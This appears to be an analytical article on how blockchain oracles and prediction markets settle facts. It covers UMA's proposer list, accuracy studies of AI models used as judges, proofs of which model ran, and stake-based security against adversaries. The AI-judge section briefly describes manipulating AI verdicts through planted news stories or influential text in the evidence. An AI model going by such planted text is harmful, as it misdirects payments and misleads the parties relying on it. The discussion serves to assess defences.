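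The chilled-goods contract could fail in the same way as the Strategy market. If the truck reaches the gate at 11:40 on Friday night and the warehouse scans it at 12:20 a.m., both sides can cite "arrives by Friday" in their favor. The parties can prevent this by writing two deadlines into the contract, one for the truck's arrival and a later one for submitting evidence. They should also agree that neither can issue a clarification alone.

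### What the newer contracts give up

UMA's main reform was to restrict who may propose answers. In August 2025 it introduced a version of its oracle that lets Polymarket limit each market to proposers on an approved list. To qualify initially, an address needed at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. Only 37 addresses qualified, but they had made 96% of all Polymarket proposals in that time. They were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else.

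On those figures, the excluded proposers made 4% of the proposals and about two thirds of the mistakes. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports fairly consistent results: in the first month of enforcement, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August. The list plausibly caused some of this fall, but comparing two single months can't show how much. UMA then lowered the requirement to five proposals in six months, and by November the list had 177 addresses.

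The reform still lets anyone challenge an answer, which is the most important check for catching lies, but only approved addresses can now propose one. Risk Labs, the company that develops UMA, manages the list of approved addresses at its own discretion, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. Critics in a discussion that PolymarketGuide summarises objected that most approved addresses were bots and that the weakness lay in checking answers, not in proposing them. The Astros market supports the second objection, because no one challenged the answer there in time.

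Nechepurenko found that a single address made 66% of the proposals in the new system in September 2025 and 45% in November. Challenges were more widely spread, and the 64 in November came from 39 addresses. Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose an answer, which is not true of markets that use the list.

Administrators gained powers over the dispute process. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the proposal that created the new contract, lets Polymarket change a question's bond, challenge window and permitted proposers until someone proposes an answer. Polymarket and Risk Labs can replace the contract's code if both sign. UMA's token holders kept their role in deciding disputes.

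In another contract, which OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026, an answer that nobody disputes during the challenge window becomes final only after an authorised "resolver" settles it. The code sets no time limit for this, so a market could stay unresolved indefinitely. OpenZeppelin found no critical or high-severity flaws, and UMA fixed all eight medium-severity ones. But the audit assumed that every administrator was honest, so it does not address what a dishonest or hacked one could do.

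These powers are useful because a complicated treaty needs a longer window than a football score, and somebody has to be able to repair a stuck request. Administrators also used the older contracts' powers sparingly, with 17 pauses or flags and ten other administrative actions in Nechepurenko's data. However, the parties to an agreement now rely on a few companies that can set the terms of a challenge or withhold the result, as well as on the proposers, challengers and voters.

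### After a wrong answer becomes final

Polymarket's terms of service describe transactions as "irreversible, final" and rule out refunds, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, but the company sometimes pays anyway. PolymarketGuide's *Refunds*, a page in a user-maintained guide, distinguishes refunds of what a trader paid, usually after faulty rules or a late listing, from the rarer compensation of traders who lost money because of a wrong result.

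The Astros market got the second treatment, and the losing side received a dollar per share. The refunds in the Barron Trump market also followed a result that Polymarket considered wrong. The market's rules required only a "preponderance of evidence" that he was involved in the DJT token, according to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA's resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*. Polymarket called the evidence conclusive, although nearly all of UMA's voters disagreed, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Says It's 'Conclusive' Barron Trump Was Involved in $DJT* (2024).

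Polymarket refused refunds over Zelenskyy's suit, a dispute that PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket's Response* attributes to unclear wording. It also gave none after the NASCAR race, according to the guide. The Star-Telegram found no notice of refunds for the Paris temperature markets in the week after the readings jumped.

The company seems to pay when it considers the result plainly wrong or its own listing faulty, and to refuse when people disagree about what the rules mean. Its refusal in the Ukraine mineral market doesn't fit this pattern, because the result contradicted the company's own clarification. Traders can't count on being paid, because the company judges its own mistakes and pays at its discretion.

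A refund also doesn't change the recorded answer, so other contracts that read it would still act on a false answer. The winners keep their money, and the company pays the losers out of its own funds. It could afford this for the $217,000 in the Astros market, but would find it much harder for a market as large as the one on Iran.

Traders who get nothing can sue a known company, as the plaintiffs did in the July 2026 lawsuit that Vigna reported. The buyer of the chilled goods, however, may know the carrier only as a blockchain address, so the buyer's best protection is to arrange a remedy before the truck leaves. For instance, the escrow could hold back a tenth of the price for 30 days, or the buyer could insure the load with someone who will accept a surveyor's report.

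## AI models as judges of fact

A smart contract can't interpret a report written in ordinary sentences, such as a surveyor's description of a spoiled load. Several groups have therefore proposed using a language model, which can interpret such reports, as the attester.

Suppose the buyer of the chilled goods agrees to pay the carrier if the load arrives "fit for sale", and their contract names an AI model as judge. When the carrier claims the money, a program outside the blockchain collects evidence, such as the temperature log, photos of the pallets and the surveyor's report. It sends the model the question, the terms and the evidence in a single request. The model returns a verdict, often with reasons and a confidence score. An oracle writes the verdict to the ledger, and the contract pays the carrier or refunds the buyer. If the question were about a public event, the program would search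 the web instead of waiting for documents from the parties.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI judges for markets in which AI agents hire each other. An ordinary smart contract can't assess the quality of complex work, so an AI judge would compare the work with the contract's constraints and return a pass or a fail. A fail would block the payment and bring in whoever oversees the market. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly, because someone may try to manipulate the judges. Allen and colleagues see a use in insurance. Fully automatic policies can so far pay only on simple triggers such as a flight delay, but a model could also read a police report or a repair shop's findings.

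The other attraction of AI judges is their low cost. An AI system that UMA built to answer Polymarket's questions costs about half a cent per question, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a thesis by Tarun Kota of Yale University. In a study by the forecasting company FutureSearch, an expert needed 13 minutes per question.

In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argued for AI judges in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, which invests in crypto companies. Under his proposal, whoever creates a market would commit the exact model version, the prompt and the permitted sources to the blockchain before anyone bets. The model would own no tokens and have no bet on the outcome, and nobody could change the rules after betting starts. Hall accepts that the model will make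 mistakes, but says it has to be predictable.

That standard is reasonable for traders, who can account for a judge's known tendencies in the prices they pay. It is less suitable for a carrier with only one truck, which can still lose the whole 10,000 dollars to a predictable mistake. But the parties to an escrow can test the judge on invented cases before they sign, which they can't do with UMA's voters.

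An AI judge's verdict can be wrong because the model misjudged sound evidence, because the evidence was false, or because someone ran a different model from the one the parties had agreed on. Experiments so far have tested almost exclusively for the first kind of error.

### How often the models are right

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test of an AI system on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each from a market with more than $100,000 in trading. The system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected complete web pages and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draw an answer from them. It was right 89.3% of the time.

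Kota published a harder test in May 2026. It used 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025, a date meant to fall after the models' training data ended. Three models each received the same web pages, at most ten per question, and answered alone. Two were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Kota calls the third GPT-5 Nano in the text of the thesis but GPT-4o in the results tables. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right on 83.43% of questions, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. Answering "No" every time would have scored 59%.

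| Category | GPT-4o on Polymarket outcomes | Three models voting on Kalshi questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 83.4% |

Kota gives two reasons to think that Chainlink's figures overstate GPT-4o's accuracy. Chainlink did not exclude events that might have been in the model's training data, and heavily traded markets concern events that the press covers well. In both tests, the models did well on sports, where an official result exists. On Kalshi's questions about companies, the vote was right only 58% of the time.

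Much of the trouble involved dates and the order of events. Chainlink found that GPT-4o struggled with questions such as whether a rise in interest rates was announced before or after a report on economic growth. In one of Kota's examples, the models had to judge whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level by the end of 2025. It had, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models took the lack of a report as evidence that it hadn't.

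UMA (2025) ran its own system, the Optimistic Truth Bot, on more than 3,000 live markets alongside the human proposers, without posting its answers to the oracle. The bot sends each question to a suitable tool, and for a share price or a match result it writes code to query a data service. It was right on 99.3% of sports and asset-price markets but only about 78% of all markets, or 95% excluding those that were too early to settle or ended in an equal split. UMA attributes the gap to the bot's caution, since it is designed to withhold an answer when its evidence is thin. A prediction market can usually wait for a second attempt, but in an escrow with a deadline, the buyer gets a refund if the bot withholds its answer for too long.

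People do better on the same task, though by how much is unclear. Allen and colleagues report that human answers to UMA's oracle are 98.2% accurate, but UMA's own post gives that number as the share of answers that nobody disputed. Some undisputed answers are false, as in the Astros market.

The best recent result comes from FutureSearch. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to settle 1,499 questions about news events. When the three disagreed, they used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for a fourth opinion. An expert checked a random sample of 100 answers and found four errors, so the true error rate is probably between 1.6% and 9.8%.

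These questions were unusually clear. The company's system had drafted 14,073 and kept only those that other AI agents rated as unambiguous and certain to be answerable, which would presumably have removed most of the disputes that reach UMA's voters. Even so, three of the 100 checked questions had no valid answer because the sources named in the rules had not published the data, and the system recognised only one of the three. According to Bosse and colleagues, the Gemini agents tended to accept the short extracts in search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. An escrow judge that did the same would rule on the chilled goods even if the agreed log was missing.

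Disputed questions are a better test for an arbitrator. In their April 2026 study of 259 Polymarket disputes, Wen and colleagues asked each of five models three times and took the majority answer.

| Model | Agreement with UMA's ruling | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
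| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The middle column measures agreement with UMA's voters, not with the truth. Its figures may be somewhat too high because a web search could have turned up the ruling, despite the instruction to ignore later information. The last column bears on Hall's argument about predictability. GPT-4o changed its answer between runs in more than a third of the disputes, so a contract that used it would have to specify in advance which run counts.

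All of these models now have stronger successors, which would probably make fewer errors on the same questions. Better models would help least where the evidence is missing, as with the S&P 500 forecasts.

### Why extra models add so little

If three models are each right 82% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time. With p as the chance that one model is right, the vote succeeds with probability

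p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is 0.55 + 0.36 for p = 0.82. In Kota's test, a simple majority was right on only 82.93% of questions, hardly better than one model.

The models often made mistakes on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. All three models were wrong on 114 of the 1,189 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent.

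This is partly because all three models in the test read the same pages. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned it, and all three models answered "No". A fourth model with the same pages would most likely have answered "No" too. Similarly, adding a twentieth oracle node doesn't help if all the nodes read the same website.

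The models also tended to interpret evidence in the same way. Another question asked whether the first budget bill of a certain kind to become law would cut at least 800 billion dollars from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The pages implied cuts of about 825 billion. All three models identified this figure but answered "No" because no page confirmed that the bill had been signed. Chainlink raises the same concern about future systems, warning that as developers train their models on increasingly similar data, a consensus among models may only repeat a common bias.

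On election questions, a vote among the models was less accurate than the best single model (91.3% versus 95%) because two mistaken models sometimes outvoted the one that was right.

Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy in this version was only 76.11%, which he attributes to confident but mistaken models talking others out of correct answers. His own data don't support that explanation. The models revised just 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two, but the debate version got 81 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote. Most of that shortfall arose before the debate began. In the first round, before the models saw each other's reasoning, all three agreed on a wrong answer about 198 times, compared with 114 in the version without debate. Something else must have differed, perhaps the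 prompts. The test is good evidence that debate doesn't help, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

### When the evidence is false

A temperature logger placed beside the cooling unit can record lower temperatures than the cargo's. An AI model that rules for the carrier based on that log has made no error of judgement, because the evidence itself was misleading. None of the experiments tested this situation. They compared the models' answers with recorded outcomes on questions where nobody was known to have falsified evidence to mislead the model.

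In *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), Caldarelli, a researcher at the University of Turin, argues that greater intelligence cannot solve the problem of getting reliable information about the outside world onto a blockchain. An AI model depends on its inputs as much as any other oracle does. He would use AI to filter data, spot anomalies and choose sources, as one layer of a larger system that still depends on trusting somebody.

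Hall also warns that an adversary could plant a story in a news outlet that the prompt names, which would be expensive with a major newspaper but perhaps feasible with a small one. He suggests naming several unrelated sources. More generally, text in the evidence can influence a model's verdict as well as inform it. In a private delivery, both parties have an interest in what the evidence contains and write much of it themselves.

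Cross-checks help only if they are independent of the people who want the false answer. UMA's bot compares its answers with the market price, which can catch an invented fact when traders are better informed. But in the Ukraine mineral market, the price of "Yes" went to 100% without any agreement between the governments. The check would have supported the false answer there, because traders were betting on how the voters would rule.

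Chainlink proposes replacing fixed lists of approved sources with a system that rates the credibility of sources as it goes. This could have reduced reliance on a map that changed overnight. But the AI judge could get those ratings wrong, and the parties could no longer know before signing which sources would count.

### Proving which model ran

Hall's proposal works only if the committed model produces the verdict, but users of a commercial AI service can't see what produces its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as substituting a smaller model, storing the model's numbers less precisely or returning an old answer to a similar question. At present, only the provider's contract with its customers deters this, according to *NanoZK* (2026). A provider can also update a model without announcing it, as the company Gensyn warns in *Introducing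 Judge*, which promotes a rival product. Committing a model's name to the blockchain therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model will produce the verdict. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall, argues that AI judges will help only if others can reproduce their decisions.

The provider could sign a receipt for every verdict, but Song notes that this is only a statement by the party under suspicion. A protected chip of the kind described earlier gives better evidence because it can attest which program and model it ran, with little overhead. The chip can have the same hardware flaws that affect oracles, and Song adds that this approach ties the service to particular processors and excludes some that large AI companies use.

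If the model is public, other people can run it again and dispute a false result. In the schemes that Allen and colleagues describe, both sides commit to a record of the whole computation. Each side then submits its state at the midpoint to a contract. If the two states match, the disagreement is in the second half of the computation; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this process narrows the dispute to one step that the contract can check itself. A single honest participant can expose a false result, as long as they have the model and the inputs.

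However, two computers can run the same model correctly and get different outputs. Processors round the results of additions, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. Verde, the system behind Gensyn's Judge, prevents this by fixing the order of the operations. Another system, TAO, accepts results that differ within a tolerance measured for each type of operation. Neither system helps customers of a closed model, because they don't have a copy of the model to rerun.

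A zero-knowledge proof can work for closed models, because it shows that a computation was correct without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. It then supplies a proof with each answer that the model with this fingerprint produced this output from this input. The proof has to cover the prompt and the evidence, or the provider could run the right model on a different question.

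Anyone can check such a proof in seconds, but producing one is slow. The prover has to redo the model's arithmetic in a form that suits the cryptography and account for every intermediate value (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). One system takes nearly 15 minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model processing 2,048 tokens (word fragments), less text than a few news articles. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and judged the extra cost far too high for the leading models.

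That overhead is falling fast. Xia and colleagues list a newer system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second on a single processor with a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. They caution against comparing such figures directly, because the systems differ in their security levels and number formats. Still, a judge that only has to read a few documents and return a short verdict may soon be practical, at least with a medium-sized model.

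Full proofs usually cover a simplified copy of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and on long texts its output can differ from that of the model customers actually use. To avoid this, Song leaves the model as it is and proves only a random sample of its calculations. If a share σ of them is wrong and the proof covers k, the chance of finding at least one wrong calculation is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

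Ten checks find an error 99.9% of the time if half the calculations are wrong, but less than 10% of the time if only 1% are wrong. Song's default setting uses many more checks but guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation, or half of the words, break the rules. This works well against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, since nearly every calculation is then wrong. The guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output. That gap is minor for most uses, but an AI judge's verdict may be a single word, so a small change could reverse it.

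Allen and colleagues' survey describes a method that needs even less computation and checks a random path through the model's internal values. It adds only milliseconds and can detect that a different model ran, but it does not yet protect against a provider who fabricates the whole record.

None of this guarantees that the evidence is true. Song also leaves out of scope whether the information returned by outside tools is true, and for an AI judge that information would include its search results.

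### Sending the hard questions to people

Allen and colleagues describe three ways to handle errors by AI models. An application can use models only where a mistake does little harm, people can review disputed answers, or the model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

Whether human review is worth its cost depends mainly on the sum at stake. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes 13 minutes per case, so each review costs $13. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, it misdirects an average of $2.50 on a $50 job and $500 on a $10,000 shipment. Reviewing every $50 job would cost more than it could save, but reviewing every $10,000 shipment is worthwhile, provided the reviewer is right more often than the model.

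When a model judges many cases, it would help to know which ones it is likely to get wrong. The wording of the terms isn't much help in predicting this. Wen and colleagues gave models the rules of Polymarket questions and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The models' answers are more informative. Kota sorted his questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average stated confidence was above or below 0.91.

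| Models' answers | Questions | Majority was right | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| All agreed, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% | 89 |

Settling only the first group automatically would cover 47% of the questions and leave 626 for people. They could correct 191 of the models' 203 wrong answers, but would also have to review 435 correct ones. The rule would probably do slightly worse on new questions, because Kota set the dividing line using the same data he tested it on. In Bosse and colleagues' study, which used better models and clearer questions, the agents disagreed on only 131 of 1,499 questions, so people would have had much less to review.

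This is a strong case for mixed systems, and Caldarelli's argument doesn't refute it. He is concerned with facts that nobody has verified, but most of Kota's questions had public answers that a person could find with a better search. Caldarelli also accepts that partial solutions can be reliable enough for particular uses.

For private agreements, though, his point exposes a weakness in the sorting rule. Disagreement between models shows that the evidence is hard to interpret, not that it is false. A clean log with a highest reading of 7.6 degrees is easy to interpret, so all three models would probably find for the carrier with high confidence, and the case would never reach a person even if the readings were false.

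UMA's plan for its bot handles this better in one respect, because a buyer who opens the container and finds warm pallets could force a review however confident the models are. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) describes the aim as a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide". The model would take over the proposer's role, and the challenge and the vote would stay as they are. But a review would depend on somebody objecting in time, while sorting by agreement sends doubtful cases to people even if nobody objects. The two rules catch different errors, and an escrow could use both.

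The reviewer also needs evidence the model did not have. For a public event, another search may be enough, but a person who sees only the carrier's log will probably reach the same verdict as the model. In the chilled-goods deal, a review is worth its price if the reviewer can put a thermometer into a pallet before the food is sold or thrown away.

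## How the designs hold up against well-resourced adversaries

Every oracle design gives someone the final say on the facts, and an adversary with enough to gain may try to bribe, threaten or impersonate whoever has it. For example, a temperature reading from a pallet settles a dispute only if nobody has paid the reviewer to misreport it. Stake-based oracles are designed to make such attacks unprofitable.

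### What the stake has to cover

An oracle is economically secure for an agreement if an adversary who forces a false answer would lose at least as much stake as the answer is worth. Liu and colleagues turn this into a minimum for the stake that voters commit. If the false answer is worth G dollars, and forcing it takes a share a of the votes, voters must commit at least

G / a

dollars between them.

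In an invented example, an oracle's voters have committed 15 million dollars, and an answer needs 65% of the votes. An adversary must control 9.75 million dollars of that stake to force a false answer. If the rules then take all of it away, an adversary who gains 5 million dollars from the false answer still loses more than it gains. The total stake needed to match that gain is 5 million divided by 0.65, or about 7.7 million dollars, so 15 million is more than enough.

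If the same voters decide three such agreements in the same week, an adversary who controls the vote could gain 15 million dollars but would still risk only 9.75 million, because the rules can take the same stake only once. Even two agreements, worth 10 million together, slightly exceed that stake. An adversary could also gain 10 million from a thousand shipments of chilled goods at 10,000 dollars each, but only if they would gain from all of them.

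This calculation also assumes that everyone with stake votes. If the holders of half the stake don't vote, only 7.5 million dollars of stake is counted, and 4.875 million is enough to decide the outcome, which is less than the value of a single 5-million-dollar agreement. Halving the token's price has the same effect, because the stake is in tokens and the agreement is in dollars. When Liu and colleagues applied UMA's past stakes to a hypothetical market worth 5 million dollars, they found dates on which all the available stake was too little to secure it. They also found that large markets had become harder to secure since 2025, as the dollar value of the stake fell.

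An attacker's gain is harder to measure than the stake because it includes bets placed elsewhere. The oracle's contract has no record of those bets, so its designers can only guess at their size. In 2019 Williams and Peterson knew of only one other proposed oracle, Augur's, whose designers had explicitly put a number on this risk.

Finally, the calculation counts the 9.75 million dollars as lost, but the adversary loses it only if somebody confiscates it. If the vote is final, an adversary who wins it keeps the stake and loses money only if the token's price falls. A 20% fall would cost 1.95 million dollars, much less than the 5 million gained.

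### Matching the stake to each agreement

Liu and colleagues argue that the central weakness of systems like UMA is that nobody has the authority to call a winning answer false. In November 2026 they published a protocol that sets the stake separately for each disputed market and adds a second review after the vote.

Claims and challenges work as in other optimistic oracles. For each challenged market, the protocol uses the open interest, which is the money that still depends on the result, to estimate how much a false answer could be worth. It then calculates the required stake and announces a reward for taking part. Voters commit stake to that market, and the vote goes ahead only if they commit enough.

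The market pays out as soon as the votes decide it, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a while. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a second authority. If the authority finds that the vote was wrong, the original payment stands, but the voters who supported the answer lose their stake, which goes towards compensating the people they cheated.

Voters may commit the same dollars to several markets, so the protocol must avoid counting them twice. It divides each market's required stake among that market's voters in proportion to their commitments, then adds up each voter's portions across all markets. No voter's total may exceed their actual stake.

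Suppose three voters in the invented oracle hold 5 million dollars each and commit the full amount to each of three agreements. Every agreement then appears to have 15 million dollars behind it. Each agreement requires about 7.69 million, or 2.56 million per voter. Two agreements would require 5.13 million from each voter, more than the 5 million each holds, so the protocol would admit one agreement and postpone the other two.

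Liu and colleagues prove that any set of markets that passes these tests is economically secure, even against a group of voters who attack several markets at once. The proof divides the gain from each false answer among the voters who supported it and shows that no voter's share exceeds the stake that voter would lose. It assumes that the protocol's estimate of the gain is not too low, that someone appeals every manipulated result in time, and that the second authority rules correctly.

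### What it costs to bring in enough voters

Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. In this protocol, voters in each market share a fixed sum in proportion to their stake, so the platform can cap its costs in advance. Working out exactly whether a given sum can attract enough stake is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Liu and colleagues use a simpler procedure that starts with the voters whose checking costs are lowest relative to their stake. It finds a group that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, though it may not find the cheapest one.

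The paper tests the protocol on 3,029 past Polymarket markets that had gone to a UMA vote, using the open interest and the voters' stakes at the time. Nobody knows what checking cost those voters, so the test uses costs drawn at random, a thousand times for each market, around three different averages. The paper also tests a more cautious method on whole voting rounds, most of which contained several markets.

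| Average cost of checking, per voter | Reward sufficient for 99% of single markets | Reward sufficient for 99% of voting rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 dollars (AI-assisted) | About 20 dollars | 200 dollars |
| 1 dollar (about 5 minutes' work) | About 120 dollars | 1,002 dollars |
| 4 dollars (about 20 minutes' work) | About 480 dollars | 4,009 dollars |

These rewards are small enough that one forfeited bond of 750 dollars, the usual amount on UMA, would cover any of the single-market figures. They are low partly because one or a few large voters often have enough stake to secure a market. The protocol then needn't pay anyone else, but very few people decide the outcome.

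The figures also exclude 24 markets, less than 1% of the sample, for which UMA's voters did not have enough total stake. Liu and colleagues call this a separate security finding about UMA, because a false answer in those markets could have been worth more than the stake needed to control the vote. The sums involved were unusually large relative to the value of UMA's stake at the time.

Twenty minutes of reading is also far less work than visiting a warehouse. The protocol assumes that voters can learn the truth from public evidence and that there is a single correct answer, so it doesn't cover the temperature of the buyer's pallets or the argument over Zelenskyy's suit.

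### Trusting the second review

The second review solves the problem of a dishonest majority, but everyone must trust the authority that carries it out. Buyers and sellers rely on the authority to punish liars, and honest voters rely on it not to punish honest voting. If an adversary could bribe this authority for $1 million, the $9.75 million in stake would no longer deter an attack, because the voters who forced a false answer would keep their stake.

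Liu and colleagues suggest sending agreements that are too large for the available stake directly to the authority. These most valuable agreements therefore depend even more than ordinary ones on the honesty of whoever conducts the review, because the stake does not protect them.

This may still be a good tradeoff. The authority acts only when someone appeals, so it can be slow, expensive and careful. It would also rarely be involved in the routine disputes that make up most of UMA's votes, such as those over answers submitted too early. But parties to a large agreement should find out who the authority is before they consider how much stake the oracle has.

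### Four kinds of adversary

The stake condition assumes an adversary who compares the loss with the gain. This fairly well describes a **rich trader**, who has plenty of money but no special access and wants to make a profit. Eisenberg moved the price of Mango's token by buying it, and bettors seem to have moved bitcoin's price the same way before Polymarket's five-minute deadlines. Deep markets and large stakes directly raise the trader's costs, so they deter manipulation unless the trader has a larger bet elsewhere.

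An **insider at the source** needs hardly any money. One edit put a false advance on the Institute for the Study of War's map, and whoever disturbed the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle probably needed little more than access to it. The stake condition offers no protection, because voters can honestly report what a genuine page shows even when the information on it is false. An insider risks a job, a career or prosecution, but only if someone can identify them.

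A **large token holder with a position** votes on an agreement and profits from one of the answers. Such holders are common on UMA, where a few wallets hold much of the voting power and voters often have bets on the outcome. The holder may have bought the tokens years earlier for other reasons, so the purchase price isn't a cost of the attack. The holder compares the gain with the expected fall in the token's value and, if a second review exists, with the chance of losing the entire stake.

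The fourth adversary is a **state indifferent to the cost**. A government may want a false answer on record for military or political reasons and treat the lost stake as an expense. Because it isn't seeking a profit, requiring more stake can't deter it by making the attack unprofitable. More stake can only make the attack more expensive, and perhaps slower and easier to notice.

### What the Binance theft shows about states

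Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the money was gone within minutes.

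Binance's own investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews, Futurism reported in November 2026. Binance also investigated the compromised laptop of one of its engineers. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that after the theft, the hackers spent days moving and exchanging the money, more than 6.3 billion dollars in total, in thousands of transactions that looked automated.

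That is over 600 times the $9.75 million at risk in the hypothetical oracle. The thieves can't spend all of it freely, because the FBI published their addresses and asked exchanges and other companies to block them. But an actor with a small part of that sum could still afford to lose the stake behind most agreements many times over.

Binance was not an isolated case. In April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading exchange on Solana, and Drift attributed the theft to a group affiliated with the North Korean state. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, stresses that the thieves exploited people's trust rather than breaking into a digital wallet. Attackers could use the same approach on someone who holds an oracle's signing key or sits on a review panel.

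These thefts are better evidence of what a state can do than of what it would want from an oracle. According to the blockchain analytics firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis, the Drift theft relied on a fictitious token whose price came from sham trades. Drift's oracle accepted that price, so the token counted as collateral worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the false price was a way to steal money. American officials say North Korea steals digital assets to raise money, so it cares about profit, and an agreement worth 10,000 dollars would hardly interest it. Neither theft shows a state accepting a loss to get a false answer, though a bet on a war or an election would give some governments a motive to do so.

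### One operator that everyone can identify

Kalshi decides outcomes itself, without voters or stakes. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract names its rules and source in advance, and the company applies them after the market closes. This takes from one hour to more than twelve.

In doubtful cases, Kalshi can pass the decision to a committee of three before any money moves. According to the January 2025 version of Kalshi's rulebook, at least two of the three must be public directors, meaning board members independent of the company. The committee has 24 hours to decide, and its decision is final. Members with an interest in the matter may not take part. If a source becomes unreliable, Kalshi can replace it, even after trading has begun.

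Kalshi's strongest defence is that it knows who its traders are. It stores each trader's identity with the trading data for at least five years, whereas Allen and colleagues list opening accounts and moving money without identification among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies. Kalshi also publishes a list of the organisations it uses as sources. Their employees may not trade on contracts that depend on their employer's data, and nobody may trade on an outcome they can influence.

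The former congressman George Santos broke that last rule, according to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). In February 2026 he traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while making public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading. Kalshi found that he had made $17,839.57. It banned him permanently and fined him $71,356, about four times his profit. The penalty took effect six months after the trades, too late to prevent the manipulation. A fine like this can deter people with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous trader can open another wallet.

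The model creates its own conflicts of interest. Kalshi lets an affiliated company trade on its platform for profit. The affiliate must keep separate systems and may not receive inside information, but the same holding company owns both Kalshi and the affiliate. The committee's members are also appointed by another of the company's committees.

Kalshi also has disputes about wording. It used a special rule for deaths to settle a $50 million market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader. A law firm then began investigating a possible class action, according to *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* (Chepkova, 2026). Traders have a much harder time finding someone to sue when they think an anonymous vote settled a market wrongly.

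Courts and regulators can give the company orders because they can reach it. In June 2026 a Michigan court temporarily barred Kalshi from offering sports bets in the state, and it later told the company to void, cancel and refund certain existing trades. Kalshi planned to sell those positions at the market price and cover any losses with its own money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), its federal regulator, blocked this plan and told Kalshi to fulfil the trades as normal. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) argued that state courts have no power to unwind such trades and that undoing even one could distort the market.

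The dispute was about whether the trades were legal, and neither authority asked Kalshi to declare a false result. But the dispute shows that a government can change who gets paid without corrupting any source. This power protects someone cheated by the operator, but it is a danger to someone whose opponent is the government.

### The designs side by side

The table covers each design in its simplest form. "Incident" means that something close to the case has happened, "model" means that researchers have analysed it mathematically or in a simulation, and "argument" means that the entry rests on reasoning alone.

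| Adversary | Design | What the adversary must corrupt | Main deterrent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich trader | Single operator | The price or event that the named source records | Known identity, fines, bans | Argument |
| Rich trader | Aggregation | Prices on enough of the exchanges | Trading losses, which grow with market depth | Incident: Mango Markets |
| Rich trader | Staked voting | Enough of the voting stake | The cost of the tokens, and slashing if a review follows | Model: Liu and colleagues |
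| Rich trader | Escalation | The other side's ability to keep posting bonds | Strangers who can join and win the bonds | Argument |
| Rich trader | AI judgement | News or prices that the model relies on | Several unrelated sources | Argument |
| Insider at the source | Single operator | The source's record, or the event itself | Trading bans, fines, a replacement source | Incident: Santos |
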